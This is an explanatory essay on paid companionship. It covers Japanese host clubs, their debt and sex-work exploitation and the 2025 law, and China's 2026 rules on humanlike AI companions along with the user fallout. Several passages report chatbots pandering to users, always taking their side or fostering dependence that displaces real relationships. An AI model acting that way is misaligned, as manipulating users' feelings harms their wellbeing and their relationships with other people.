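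Several hosts sit with a newcomer and give her their business cards. If she comes back, she names one of them as her host. At the club Fantasy, customers could not later switch hosts, though a host could have as many customers as he liked. Takeyama calls this the "monogamous designation system". Lisa, a mother of two, chose a young host almost at random and soon preferred an older colleague, Koji, but she could switch to him only when her own host quit three months later.

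After that, most of the money comes from drinks. A bottle of sparkling water can cost 6,000 yen (about US$40), and a tower of champagne glasses can raise a bill to millions of yen, according to The Independent's *Japan cracks down on ‘host bar’ culture after accusations of predatory behaviour*. A popular host moves between tables, so his customers compete for his time by buying drinks. In *Beauty of seduction in a Tokyo host club* (2006), Takeyama watched a 31-year-old part-time worker called Megumi wait while her host sat with a woman who had just opened a new bottle. Megumi ordered champagne, and he hurried back. She paid over 110,000 yen that night. The host told Takeyama that he planned his moves between tables to look popular.

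Hosts also keep in touch between visits. Shin sent Takeyama a message the next day to ask how her research was going. His later messages were shorter and less personal, and they stopped after she told him she had permission to do her research at another club.

Some hosts also spend a little of their own money on customers. Shin insisted on paying a 4,000-yen bill at a bar after the club closed. Another customer, a woman in her fifties, took the one dinner her host had paid for as a sign that he thought she was special, although she paid much larger bills at the club. Small gifts like these make it harder for a customer to tell whether time with her host is a date or part of his sales work.

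The host has strong reasons to sell. At Fantasy, a host's monthly sales determined his pay, his rank and when he started work. The newest hosts arrived at 6:30 in the evening to clean, while the best sellers came at nine, often with customers they had already met that evening. The club displayed its top hosts' photographs and kept everyone's time cards in order of sales, with the worst sellers' cards near the floor.

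Hide, a 33-year-old former computer salesman, earned a fixed 4,000 yen a night. If he worked from 6:30 until the early shift ended at one, that came to about 615 yen an hour. The club fined hosts 5,000 yen if they had no customer on a Sunday, so Hide could lose money by working that night. Top hosts made the equivalent of US$10,000 to US$20,000 a month. Nearly a third of new hosts left within six months.

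The gap between top and bottom hosts persists. Yajo, a 27-year-old host quoted in The Independent, said that new hosts make around 180,000 yen (about US$1,200) a month before tax and grooming costs, and that the pressure to rank leads many of them to manipulate customers. A single rich customer can change a host's rank. One host told Takeyama about a woman who spent more than 100 million yen on a man at the bottom of the ranking and made him number one. That story may be exaggerated, but new hosts hear stories like it and stay in the job.

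### Pseudo-romance

Hosts call what they sell *gijiren'ai*, or "pseudo-romance". Ryu, a veteran at Fantasy, told Takeyama that a host first obeys his customer so that she will like him. Once he is sure that she loves him, he gradually takes control without her noticing. Ryu also said that hosts can seduce only women who are willing. Both claims can be true, because a woman may willingly begin a pseudo-romance without agreeing to what it later becomes.

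Some customers perform affection as deliberately as the hosts do. Yuki, a 46-year-old housewife, said she acted as if she adored her host because he then treated her better and she enjoyed herself more. The writer Usagi Nakamura, who reportedly spent 15 million yen at host clubs in 2001, was less comfortable with her position. She said the customer starts out in charge and cannot tell when the host takes over.

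Other customers and hosts give incompatible accounts of the same relationship. Sachiko, a widow with two daughters, fell for a new host called Hikaru on her first visit and thought he felt the same. She said she liked him as a person who happened to be a host. By 2005, she had spent more than US$600,000 on him. Hikaru told Takeyama that he was not attracted to Sachiko but acted as if he loved her because she dreamed of that. He was grateful to her and sometimes felt bad, and reminded himself that it was a job.

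Takeyama's access to both sides makes her evidence unusually good. But the club let her work only the early shift, when the customers were mostly office workers, housewives, nurses and business owners. The later shift mainly served young hostesses and sex workers, so she saw less of the women most like those in recent debt cases.

The customers have probably changed as well. Arata Sakamoto, who runs a charity in Kabukicho called Rescue Hub, told AFP that the main customers used to be successful businesswomen, but more are now girls with "no place to be" (CTV News, 2025). He said they feel accepted at a host club, although they have to pay for it.

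### How a tab becomes a debt

Many clubs let a customer drink on credit (*urikake*), without a bank checking whether she can afford it. The host may offer to cover the bill for her, which makes the loan look like a favour.

Accounts differ on who loses the money if she never pays. SoraNews24 reports that the customer often owes the club directly. But the political scientist David Leheny, reviewing *Staged Seduction* in *Pacific Affairs*, writes that hosts can end up in debt to their clubs when customers leave bills unpaid. Both can be true if a club lends to the customer and makes her host liable for the loan. That would give him his own reason to chase her for the money. He could also tell her, perhaps truthfully, that the club will punish him if she doesn't pay.

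Between December 2023 and March 2024, Tokyo's consumer affairs centre ran a special advice service for people with host club problems. The centre's report (2024) covers 87 consultations. The people in trouble were 28.6 years old on average, and the average sum involved was more than 5 million yen (over US$30,000). Many had started with small bills, learned that they could pay later, and then spent more and more. About 16% had met the host through a dating app, and one of these women discovered that he was a host only after they had got to know each other.

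A woman in her forties owed 8 million yen and said the club was threatening to make her sell her house. A woman in her twenties said her host had threatened to collect her debt from her parents and hinted that she should work in the sex industry. A teenager was already working in the sex industry because the host she lived with had made her spend money at his club. All three had sought help, so the average debt of ordinary customers must be far lower.

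A host who wants an indebted customer to do sex work may introduce her to a scout, a recruiter for brothels and pornography producers. The business that hires her then pays for the introduction, an arrangement called "scout back". Some hosts or clubs receive this money, so they can profit from the same woman three times, through her original drinks, the introduction fee and whatever she spends at the club from her new wages.

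Unseen Japan's *Japan Host Club Shut Down for Trapping Women In Debt* describes a case that shows each step. A shop worker in her twenties, called Tanaka in the article, went to LOVE, a Kabukicho club, because she was lonely after work. A host, "Sato", phoned her that night and talked for about two hours. When she said she could not afford another visit, he gave her 30,000 yen to spend there. Afterwards, he took her to dinner and a hotel. Tanaka took the cash as kindness, but it was a small investment, like Shin's bar bill.

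Tanaka began to spend up to 2 million yen in a night and eventually owed 10 million yen (about US$64,000). She left her shop job to work in a brothel after Sato introduced her to a scout. Unseen Japan reports that she took up the work voluntarily, but also that Sato threatened her with worse conditions if she stopped before repaying him. Another woman, quoted by The Independent, earned up to 500,000 yen a month from sex work. At that rate, Tanaka would have needed 20 months to clear her debt, even if she had spent nothing on food, rent or the club.

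Police arrested Sato, and in May 2024 Tokyo's public safety commission revoked the club's licence. It was the first time the authorities had cited the credit system in closing a club. The owners and staff cannot work in the trade for five years. Tanaka has since left sex work and married.

Her case was one of many. From January 2023 to December 2025, police took action against 436 people in 194 cases involving abusive host clubs, according to a National Police Agency briefing from July 2026. Of these people, 40% were hosts and 31% were other club staff. The rest were touts, people from the sex industry and scouts. The large share of other club staff suggests the problem extends beyond a few rogue hosts.

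### The law of 2025

In December 2024, an expert panel convened by the police agency called for strict restrictions. Its report found that driving customers into debt and then into prostitution caused "serious mental and physical harm over a sustained period of time" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2024). Parliament revised the law on entertainment businesses the following May, and most of the changes took effect on 28 June 2025.

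The penalties vary widely, as a summary by the police in Kagoshima Prefecture (2025) makes clear:

| Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Lying about prices, exploiting a customer's romantic feelings to make her order, or serving things she did not order | No criminal penalty, but the club risks official orders, suspension or loss of its licence |
| Intimidating a customer into ordering or paying | Up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen |
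| Intimidating or enticing a customer to raise the money through prostitution, other sex work or pornography | The same |
| Paying for the introduction of a sex worker (the "scout back" fee) | The same, for the sex business that pays |
| Running a club without a licence | Up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million yen, or up to 300 million yen for a company |

The maximum fine of 300 million yen (about US$2 million), which news reports often quote, applies to companies that commit licensing offences, not to a host who tells a customer that he loves her.

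A host breaks the rule on romantic feelings only if he knows that a customer has feelings for him and uses them to distress her into ordering. Tokyo Weekender (2025) gives the examples of telling her that she won't be able to see him again unless she spends more, or that the club will demote him. A police poster also lists "If you don't want to break up, order champagne" and "If I make number one, let's get married". Da Pao described a milder form of this pressure in AI companion apps.

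Ran Sena, who owns the Kabukicho club Platina, told AFP that the law was too vague. He asked whether he would have to turn away a customer who said she was about to fall in love with him. The official wording does not require this, because her feelings alone break no rule. But he is right that some cases are unclear. If a host tells a customer who loves him that he has had a bad month, she will understand that he wants her to spend more, even though he has made no threat.

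Proof is another difficulty. SoraNews24 expects the police to struggle to show that a host faked his feelings, though a police source suggested they could use evidence that he said the same things to other customers. Customers who want their money back face a similar problem. Since a 2018 amendment, Japan's Consumer Contract Act has let people cancel some contracts that a seller obtained by exploiting their affection. The customer must show that she wrongly believed the seller felt the same way, and Osaka Prefecture's guidance suggests using messages, diaries and other customers' accounts as evidence. A customer like Yuki, who knew that both of them were acting, would therefore have no claim on this ground, but Sachiko might have had one.

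The police also changed their guidance so that clubs may no longer advertise a host's sales or ranking, or urge customers too strongly to support him. Clubs covered the slogans on their Kabukicho billboards with black tape. Sena said hosts no longer knew what to strive for. Customers could no longer see from a favourite host's place on a billboard that their money was helping him.

### Credit remains legal

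Clubs can still offer credit, although Jiji's summary of the law, which mentions customers becoming "heavily indebted", could suggest otherwise. The official summaries list no ban on tabs, and the police agency's assessment of the bill (2025) explains that the bill targeted abusive ways of building up and collecting debt. A club can let a customer drink on credit if it tells her the price, serves only what she ordered and does not manipulate or threaten her.

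In 2024, the Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan, then in opposition, drafted a stricter bill and put it before parliament. It would have required clubs to take steps to prevent customers from running up debts out of proportion to their means. The party pointed out that large debts were not illegal in themselves, which made it hard for police to prevent abuse. Kabukicho clubs had promised to stop offering credit, but the party said nobody could confirm that the promise was working.

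A limit on debt would have been easier to enforce in one respect, since a court can check a bill more easily than it can judge a host's sincerity. But it would have protected women like Akemi, a customer discussed below, only if they were borrowing, not if they paid in cash earned from sex work.

### Police figures before and after the law

All the main police figures fell in 2025, according to Jiji:

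| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People facing police action | 207 | 143 | −31% |
| Administrative penalties on clubs | 707 | 251 | −64% |
| Consultations with police | 2,776 | 2,369 | −15% |

The law was in force for only half of 2025, so it cannot explain the whole year's decline. The 2024 total was also unusually high because it included most of the 203 penalties that resulted from 729 police inspections in November and December 2023. Without those penalties, it would be about 500, still twice the 2025 figure.

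Police kept inspecting clubs as penalties fell, though less enforcement might explain part of the drop. In 2025, they inspected 1,083 clubs, nearly every one in the country, and issued about 23 penalties per 100 inspected, compared with about 28 per 100 after the inspections of late 2023. This rough comparison suggests that clubs were breaking the rules only slightly less often. A police circular from Kumamoto Prefecture shows that officers had instructions in June 2025 to use penalties effectively against abusive clubs, so at least the official policy was not to ease off.

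Penalties are a poor measure of harm to customers, because a club can display its prices and still manipulate its customers. Failing to display prices was among the most common offences in the earlier crackdown, along with admitting minors and operating without the right licence.

Consultations come closer to measuring harm because customers and their families start them. They fell least, and the 2025 total was still 13% higher than the 2,089 recorded in 2022. But they also depend on publicity. Women learned from news coverage in 2023 and 2024 that the police would listen, and fewer reports could reflect less coverage. A woman who still loves her host is also unlikely to report him, however much she owes.

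Concealment is the hardest explanation to test. A police official told Jiji that abuses were continuing and promised to act against "law-evasive business models", without describing them. A host could lend the money himself instead of putting the drinks on the club's tab, ask for payment in advance, or make his demands face to face, where they leave no record. The first publicised arrest under the new ban on pushing customers into sex work depended on social media messages that a 20-year-old host in Fukuoka used in August 2025 to coax a customer into prostitution to pay her bill. Police arrested him that November. Some hosts had already begun sending women abroad to avoid prostitution charges in Japan, according to Unseen Japan's *New Law Would Restrict Japan’s Host Clubs From Pushing Customers Into Prostitution*.

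Some abuse probably declined, since clubs now risk their licences for conduct that used to be legal, but the figures don't show how much. The police agency plans to judge the law by counting penalties and arrests, but both numbers can rise because officers work harder or fall because hosts become more careful. The Tokyo consumer centre recorded the average debt of women who seek help, which would be a better measure if someone collected it every year.

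### Whether customers knowingly buy a fantasy

People in the industry argue that adults go to host clubs knowing what is for sale. Some customers agree. A 26-year-old woman at Platina told AFP that some hosts are bad enough to brainwash people, but that women should know better than to drink more than they can afford. Hendry (2016), in a review of *Staged Seduction*, concludes that most people in the clubs know about the flattery and are complicit in it. A host called Narumi, quoted in The Independent, says that the vast majority of customers have nothing to do with the debt problem.

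Narumi is probably right about most customers. In 2025, police received only about two consultations per club, and even if most women in trouble stay silent, many more customers must come to no serious harm. But a single big spender, whom hosts call a *futoi kyaku* ("fat customer"), can decide a host's rank. A club could therefore have mostly contented customers and still depend on women in debt, though nobody seems to have published the share of clubs' income that comes from them.

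"Knowingly" can also mean several things. A customer may know that hosts flirt for a living and still believe that hers is the exception. Sachiko had thought flirting with hosts was stupid until she met Hikaru. Many hosts work hard to create that belief. Yajo called false promises of marriage "a common trick", and John Reno, a star host who owns a club himself, told AFP that such promises were "outright fraud". A woman who orders champagne because a host has promised to marry her expects a marriage, so she is not knowingly buying a fantasy.

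Agreeing to a fantasy also does not mean agreeing to how a club collects its money. Even if Tanaka had known from the first phone call that Sato was acting, she would not have consented to his threats when she wanted to leave the brothel. The defence does not cover her case, or that of the woman whose club wanted her to sell her house.

Visits to host clubs can end badly even when nobody has threatened or lied to the customer. A 20-year-old woman with no family told AFP that she had spent more than 10 million yen on hosts in two years and went into sex work to repay her debt. She had wanted to be loved, and thought that life would not be worth living if her host hated her. She may have understood the prices, but she had no one else to turn to, and a clearer price list would not have changed that.

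Akemi is the hardest case for both sides. Takeyama's *Commodified Romance in A Tokyo Host Club* describes how she, a woman in her mid-thirties, spent over 100 million yen on one host in eight years, about a million yen a month. She became a sex worker to keep him at the top of the ranking. The relationship ended when her money ran out, and she was still in the sex industry when Takeyama met her. But Akemi insisted that "he never asked me to do so". She said she did it mainly for herself and felt more love as things got harder.

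Her account deserves respect, but she had also come to believe that the host was really her boyfriend. If he encouraged that belief to keep her spending, her choice was free but based on false information. Otherwise, she made a ruinous choice that many people also make for partners they don't pay. The 2025 ban on pushing customers into sex work would not have helped her, because she says nobody pushed her. The new limits on advertising might have helped a little, since she was paying to keep him at number one.

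## The removal of AI companions in China in July 2026

Japan's 2025 law forbids a host from selling a customer drinks by exploiting her feelings for him. China put comparable limits on chatbots in its Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026. By then, two of the country's biggest AI apps had switched off their user-created characters.

### What the Measures require

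China's internet regulator and four other government bodies issued the Measures on 10 April. According to the full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 (2026), the Measures cover services offered to the public in China that use AI to imitate a person's character and ways of thinking and communicating, and that sustain an emotional interaction with the user. Tools for customer service, work, teaching and research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

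The main rules differ for adults and minors:

| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives | Allowed | Banned |
| Other humanlike companions | Allowed | Allowed, but under-14s need a guardian's consent |
| Inducing dependence that damages real relationships | Banned | Banned |
| Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Required | Required |

The ban on inducing dependence applies to companies that pander excessively to users. A separate article forbids services whose goals include replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or getting them addicted. It is not against the rules for an adult to prefer talking to her chatbot over her friends, and the company is apparently in violation only if it encouraged that preference.

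Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who seem addicted. But in the translated text, the reminder applies to everyone, and users who show signs of dependence must also get a pop-up with a notice that they are talking to an AI. Jade Gu, who talks to her AI boyfriend for about three hours a day, would see one reminder a day if she talked to him without a break.

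An earlier draft of the rules was stricter. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that it would have banned simulated relatives for elderly users and required companies to hand conversations about suicide to human staff. Every companion company would have had to keep people on call. The final version drops the ban and doesn't mention a human operator, but it does require companies to offer help and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

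Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (under US$30,000), and the maximum applies only if someone's life or health has suffered. But regulators can also make a company suspend new registrations or close the service.

### Why companies removed legal companions

ByteDance told users of its Doubao chatbot on 3 July that agents would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). A day later, Alibaba announced plans to disable Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and the rest by 15 July. Tencent had already removed the companions from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June.

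Zhu Jun, then a vice-president at ByteDance, said in May 2024 that users had created more than 8 million agents on Doubao (字母榜's *那些赛博“失恋”的年轻人* (2026)). That figure was two years old when the agents disappeared, and it is a poor measure of how many people lost a companion they cared about, because some agents were tutors or other tools and people abandon many of the characters they try. An entrepreneur who closed a companion app in 2025 said that users often opened a whole series of characters without typing a word (刘, 任 and 陈's *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时* (2026)). Each user might want a long relationship with only two or three.

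A ByteDance employee told the same reporters that the Measures were the direct cause of the shutdown. Doubao could not vet so many characters before and during conversations. It also could not just remove the romantic ones, because users were having romances with agents designed as tools, such as those for practising a spoken language. A language tutor loses its exemption once it takes part in a sustained emotional relationship.

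The law probably determined the timing of the removal, but the agents also earned too little to be worth defending. Li Di, who runs the AI company Nextie, told 中国新闻周刊 that most companion products cost about ten yuan in computing for every yuan they can be expected to earn (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) also mentioned limited commercial prospects.

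ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, which shows that it did not think the law banned AI partners for adults. MiniMax, which runs Xingye, told 刘 and colleagues that it planned no major changes to its business. He Qianggao, a lawyer they interviewed, recommended keeping companions in a separate product so that a general chatbot would not have to meet both sets of rules. A separate product also limits the damage if something goes wrong, because a suspension of new accounts would hurt Doubao, which had 345 million monthly users, far more than it would hurt Maoxiang, which had about 257,000 daily users in May.

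### The dispute over the rules

Protecting children is the clearest reason for regulation. An executive who had studied several AI companion companies told 刘 and colleagues that some products targeted girls of about 14 in small cities, who would chat for two or three hours at a time and were willing to pay. In May, Chinese media found companion apps that let users skip youth mode with one tap, and some that charged for intimate scenes.

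In a 2025 national survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). At least as the state news agency summarises it, the survey didn't establish whether AI had made these children withdraw or whether withdrawn children had turned to AI.

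The argument for protecting adults depends more on expert opinion. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told 中国新闻周刊 that a relationship without risk can weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts. The experience of A Chuan, an illustrator, fits this. She built an AI artist on Doubao after a five-year relationship ended. She told 字母榜 that it always took her side, which eventually frightened her because nobody in real life would. She had mostly stopped talking to it before the shutdown was announced. 中国新闻周刊 also interviewed Cheng Lu, a user who had the opposite experience. Her agent told her she deserved love without having to do anything for it, and she became less sensitive about her relationships with people.

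Critics object that nobody can tell where comfort ends and excessive pandering begins. Liu Wei, who heads a human-computer interaction laboratory in Beijing, pointed out that attachment grows over many conversations, so checking single messages will miss it. He suggested looking for specific signs instead, such as a character disparaging the user's real relationships. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) call for clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also argue that the Measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take their mental state into account.

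Vague rules make a blanket withdrawal more attractive to companies. Li Ziyi, who lost an AI partner, complained that the companies had removed everything without distinguishing adults from minors or harmful content from harmless. But regulators share the responsibility if the companies could not tell which agents were safe to keep. Li Di was more forgiving and thought the industry might need to overcorrect before settling on reasonable limits.

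The rules also don't address the reasons people turn to chatbots. Ruirui, who is about to start her last year of high school, has a disease that affects her legs, and classmates used to insult her. She told her AI companion never to look down on her. If she is under 18 and the character counts as a partner, the law now forbids a company to offer it to her, but it doesn't stop classmates from insulting her. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who want comfort.

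Some Chinese people suspect that the government restricted AI companions to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) that the authorities ban any app that absorbs women so much that they don't have children. The text of the Measures does not support this suspicion, because it bans virtual partners for minors but allows them for adults, the people a government trying to raise births would target. The suspicion is still understandable, since the government openly encourages births and AI boyfriends appeal mainly to women. A wish for more marriages may have influenced the concern about "real relationships", though no public evidence shows that it did.

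### Grief, complaints and lost conversations

Many users had less than two weeks to say goodbye. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and told ABC News it was as if their parents had forced them to separate. Some users spoke of an "emotional void" in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

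Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, messaged an agent called Ai Rui after work, often at nearly one in the morning. On their last evening, she asked what he wanted for dinner, and he chose her beef stew. According to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), she replied asking him to wait for her to come home, but the system had already deleted him, and she did not try to rebuild him.

For people who had modelled agents on the dead, the shutdown felt like a second bereavement. Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice and entered his history and their memories, and the shutdown notice came four days after she finished. Li Hui had given the agent modelled on her father only three facts: that he was her father, that he had died in a car accident in 2015, and that he called her by her childhood name. In 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), she says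 she used it to tell him about her flat, her marriage and her child. Adults may still legally use such agents, so these losses resulted from the companies' decisions.

Users complained to the companies, the authorities and consumer websites, and one young man had 500 grams of fresh cow dung sent to the address of the platform's founder. Complaints platforms had collected nearly 1,000 complaints by mid-August. That is few compared with 8 million agents, but most people who are upset never file a complaint. Some users insisted that they were defending their "digital intellectual property" and were not emotionally dependent. 冷杉RECORD attributes this insistence partly to strategy and partly to shame.

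The Measures give users the right to copy their chat histories, but they don't specify how easy copying must be. Doubao let people take screenshots or select messages and share them as text, but it had no button to export everything. A user with tens of thousands of messages had to scroll through and tick them one by one. Nanchu, who has a bad back, spent nearly 30 hours at her computer saving hers. On 15 October, Doubao was due to delete any chat histories that remained.

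Moving to Maoxiang also solved only part of the problem. 刘 and colleagues reported that users could transfer some data, but not the agent's memory of past conversations. 冷杉RECORD describes an option to select chats by hand and import them. This did not help Xiaojing, a postgraduate student who had talked to the same game character for 673 days, because someone else had created the character. Another user found that her character on Maoxiang ran out of "energy" after 15 to 20 minutes. She could wait, watch an advertisement or pay 25 yuan a month.

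Sixth Tone reports that after the closures, many people moved from Doubao and Qwen to several other chatbots, which began to check their identities.

### Paying to revive a companion

Some users wanted the same companion back and were willing to pay for help. Unlike a commissioned cosplayer, who plays the character, the worker restores the software that plays it.

Rebuilding a removed companion starts with recovering the old conversations. Because most models cannot reread years of messages before each reply, someone has to summarize the character's personality, habits and shared history, connect the summary to a model, and adjust the settings until the character sounds right. A cloned voice needs recordings and more adjustment. Zhan Wei, a user in Shenzhen, had spent three days tuning her original agent, including whether his voice rose or fell at the end of particular words.

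Yezi, who had modelled an agent called Jianwen on her former boyfriend, went through most of these steps in a few days. She paid to have 35,000 messages exported, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and connected a model to a popular role-play program. 冷杉RECORD doesn't report how much she paid, or whether she paid a person or bought software. The new Jianwen had no sense of time, so he could no longer remind her to go to bed, and he seemed to have no life of his own. Yezi was still happy to have him back.

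The clearest case of hired human help came before the shutdown. Luo Mengmeng built an agent of her late grandfather in 2025, but none of Doubao's voice settings sounded like him. She sent his old voice messages to a seller on Taobao and received a clone of his voice. 澎湃新闻 doesn't report what she paid.

Other reports of paid revival do not involve paying anyone to restore a companion. The headline of 徐 and 唐 (2026), *付费“复活”AI恋人，“人机恋”的本质是孤独的镜像吗？*, refers to paying to "revive" AI lovers. The article's example is Jiaqi, 24, who forgot to renew a 35-yuan monthly membership and found that her companion no longer recognised her. He gradually returned to normal after she paid the app.

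No published source appears to give the price of hiring a person to restore a lost companion, or the number of people who offer the service. Unpaid help probably keeps prices down. A friend in computing spent seven or eight hours recovering two years of conversations for Qihai, a young media worker. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a postgraduate student at Peking University, released his own export tool for free. More than 200 people bookmarked his instructions, and dozens reported that they had revived their agents. Sellers can still charge people who find the instructions too difficult, but AI can increasingly guide those people through the process or do it for them.

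Revival is also a poor basis for steady work. A cosplayer can meet the same client every few months, but a client whose companion has been restored may never need the technician again. The technician could keep the client by hosting the companion for a monthly fee, but anyone who did this for the public would probably have to follow the Measures too. A woman who runs a model on her own computer for herself is not offering a service to the public, and no company can withdraw the model. Nanchu's plan is less secure, because her small program will connect to a model that a company operates.

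Technicians cannot guarantee that they will restore the character the customer remembers. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that a companion's personality comes from its written profile, the underlying model, the system that selects memories and the safety rules. The chat log preserves the companion's past replies, but a different model may answer the next message differently. Qihai, whose agent was Lu Chen from the otome game *Light and Night*, refused to build a replacement because she felt that he would no longer be himself on another platform.

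Demand for this work could continue outside China. The American company Character.AI, which had about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and warned that it might close if it found no buyer. It said that users could export their data if it closed, which would spare them the hardest part of what Doubao's users faced.

### Whether users turned to people instead

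The withdrawal looks like a natural experiment because it changed one thing for many people at once and was outside researchers' control. If AI companions are substitutes for paid human company, more people should have hired cosplayers or human chat partners after losing them. If they are complements, bookings should have fallen, probably more slowly, as fewer people became attached to a character they then wanted to meet.

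No published data on prices, orders or searches show which happened. Some popular cosplayers charged more in July 2026, but the report that mentioned it attributed the increase to the summer holidays. This is plausible because students make up much of the market and have more free time in summer. The seasonal increase could also hide a small one caused by the shutdown.

The best available evidence is what users did next, and it suggests a shift to other software. Yezi and Nanchu began rebuilding their agents, and other chatbots reportedly gained users. Cheng Yu went without a replacement. None of the reports mentions any of these women hiring a person to play her lost companion. But journalists were looking for people in mourning, so they would have been less likely to feature a woman who had happily moved on to a cosplayer.

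This result is unsurprising, given the cost and inconvenience of hiring a cosplayer. A day usually costs 300 to 800 yuan, as much as 12 to 32 months of Maoxiang membership, and the cosplayer would not be available to Cheng Yu at one in the morning. Paid chat partners are closer substitutes for AI companions, so orders at the Taobao shops that rent out virtual lovers would be more revealing than cosplay bookings. No one publishes data on those orders.

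Even good data would be hard to interpret, because AI companionship remained available. Xingye and Maoxiang stayed open, and the new app EVE was competing for the same customers. Most users could still have an AI companion, but they had to pay for a subscription, spend hours moving a character or accept a worse version. Not everyone lost their companion on the same day, either. Wu Han, who had created a gentle older sister, noticed in April that the character had turned cold and refused to hug her because she was too young.

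A researcher could remove some of the seasonal effect by comparing growth over the summer with growth in the previous year:

*Effect* = (August 2026 bookings ÷ June 2026 bookings) − (August 2025 bookings ÷ June 2025 bookings)

If bookings rose by 20% in the summer of 2025 and by 30% in the summer of 2026, the difference of 10 percentage points would still include the effects of EVE and of any popular new game character. Xianyu could supply counts of listings and enquiries, but not of completed commissions, since most payments go through WeChat. Cosplayers could get a more direct answer by asking on the forms they already send to clients whether an AI used to play the character.

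## What buyers pay for

Sellers of companionship in China and Japan all offer some mix of persona, attention and physical presence. But their customers also pay for exclusivity (affection that other customers don't get), status among other customers, and freedom from obligation (comfort they don't have to return).

| | Persona | Attention | Presence | Exclusivity | Status | Freedom from obligation |
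|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Any character, and often editable | At any hour, within the plan's limits | None | Seems complete | None | Almost complete |
| Paid chat partner | A role the client picks | At agreed times | None | None | None | High |
| Cosplay commission | A game character | All day | Yes, with agreed touch | For the day, or longer at a high price | Little | High, after some preparation |
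| Rental partner | Slight | For the booked hours | Yes, often without touch | For the booked hours | None | High |
| Stand-in relative | A family role | During the event | Yes | None | None | Low, because the client must keep up the lie |
| Host club | The host's own, with acted love | Shared between tables | Yes | Customers compete for it | High | Low, especially for a customer in debt |

An article on 虎嗅网 explains the appeal of having no obligations to an AI companion. Someone who complains to a friend for half an hour has to listen when the friend is upset, and someone who wants her partner to remember her birthday has to remember his.

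The largest bills have been for exclusivity and status. Lin An spent 60,000 yuan on a cosplayer who agreed to play one character for nobody else, and Akemi spent more than 100 million yen keeping her host at number one. Having more performers would not lower either price much, because Lin An wanted one particular woman and a club has only one top host. A chatbot can give every user a character who seems to be theirs alone at no extra charge, but it can't give them the satisfaction of outspending other customers.

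### The price of an hour

The table below converts prices at round rates of 7 yuan and 150 yen to the US dollar. It leaves out the cost of meals and outings, which clients of cosplayers and rental partners pay separately.

| Service | Price and hours | Yuan per hour |
|---|---|---|
| EVE companion app, cheapest plan | 68 yuan a month, three hours a day | 0.76 |
| EVE, most expensive plan | 328 yuan a month, three hours a day | 3.64 |
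| Virtual lover in China, 2014–2018 | 450 to 1,999 yuan a month, one hour a day | 15 to 67 |
| Jade Gu's cosplay commission | 720 yuan, seven to eight hours | 90 to 103 |
| Rental partner in Japan | 3,000 to 6,000 yen an hour | 140 to 280 |
| Megumi's night at a host club, 2003–2005 | 110,000 yen, assuming four hours | about 1,280 |

The host club figure is the least certain. Megumi shared her host with other tables. If he sat with her for one of the four hours, she paid about 5,100 yuan for that hour. Akiko Takeyama's introductory visit cost 5,000 yen, or about 58 yuan an hour over the same four hours. A newcomer can therefore pay less per hour than Gu pays her cosplayer, while a regular can pay many times more.

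Prices for commissions vary too. Sixth Tone reported 100 to 200 yuan an hour in 2023, whereas the usual range in July 2026 works out at 43 to 114 yuan. In Hong Kong, an 18-year-old who wears insoles to reach 1.77 metres charged HK$200 for an evening, according to The Young Reporter's *Young cosplayers in Hong Kong turn passion into profit* (2025), or about 45 yuan an hour if the evening lasted four hours. Better chatbots may have lowered prices, but more women also began to offer commissions in those years, and the outlets may have asked different performers.

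Gu's commission costs 119 to 136 times as much per hour as EVE's cheapest plan. This ratio depends heavily on how much the app's user chats. Someone who chatted for only 20 minutes a day on that plan would pay 6.80 yuan an hour. EVE's plans also limit conversation, and if three hours a day required the most expensive one, the ratio would fall to between 25 and 28. Mohammad (2025), in *Romance 3.0*, reports that Maoxiang sold unlimited text and voice chat on Apple devices for 78 yuan a month, which still makes the commission more than 100 times as expensive.

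The gap in total spending is much smaller than the gap in hourly price. Three commissions a year cost Gu 2,160 yuan, less than three times the 816 yuan for a year of EVE's cheapest plan. (Gu uses Xingye, where a basic monthly card cost 12 yuan in 2025, so her own ratio may be higher.) AI companionship is cheap per hour partly because users spread the subscription fee over so many hours. A cosplayer's client buys a rare event that she may plan for weeks and think about long afterwards, and dividing the fee by seven or eight hours leaves out most of that.

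A cosplayer gives up a day for one client, while a company can run the same software for thousands of users at once. The price gap partly reflects this difference in costs, so it does not show that people value human company a hundred times as much as AI company. Prices also leave out consumer surplus, which is probably large for users like Chi Cheng.

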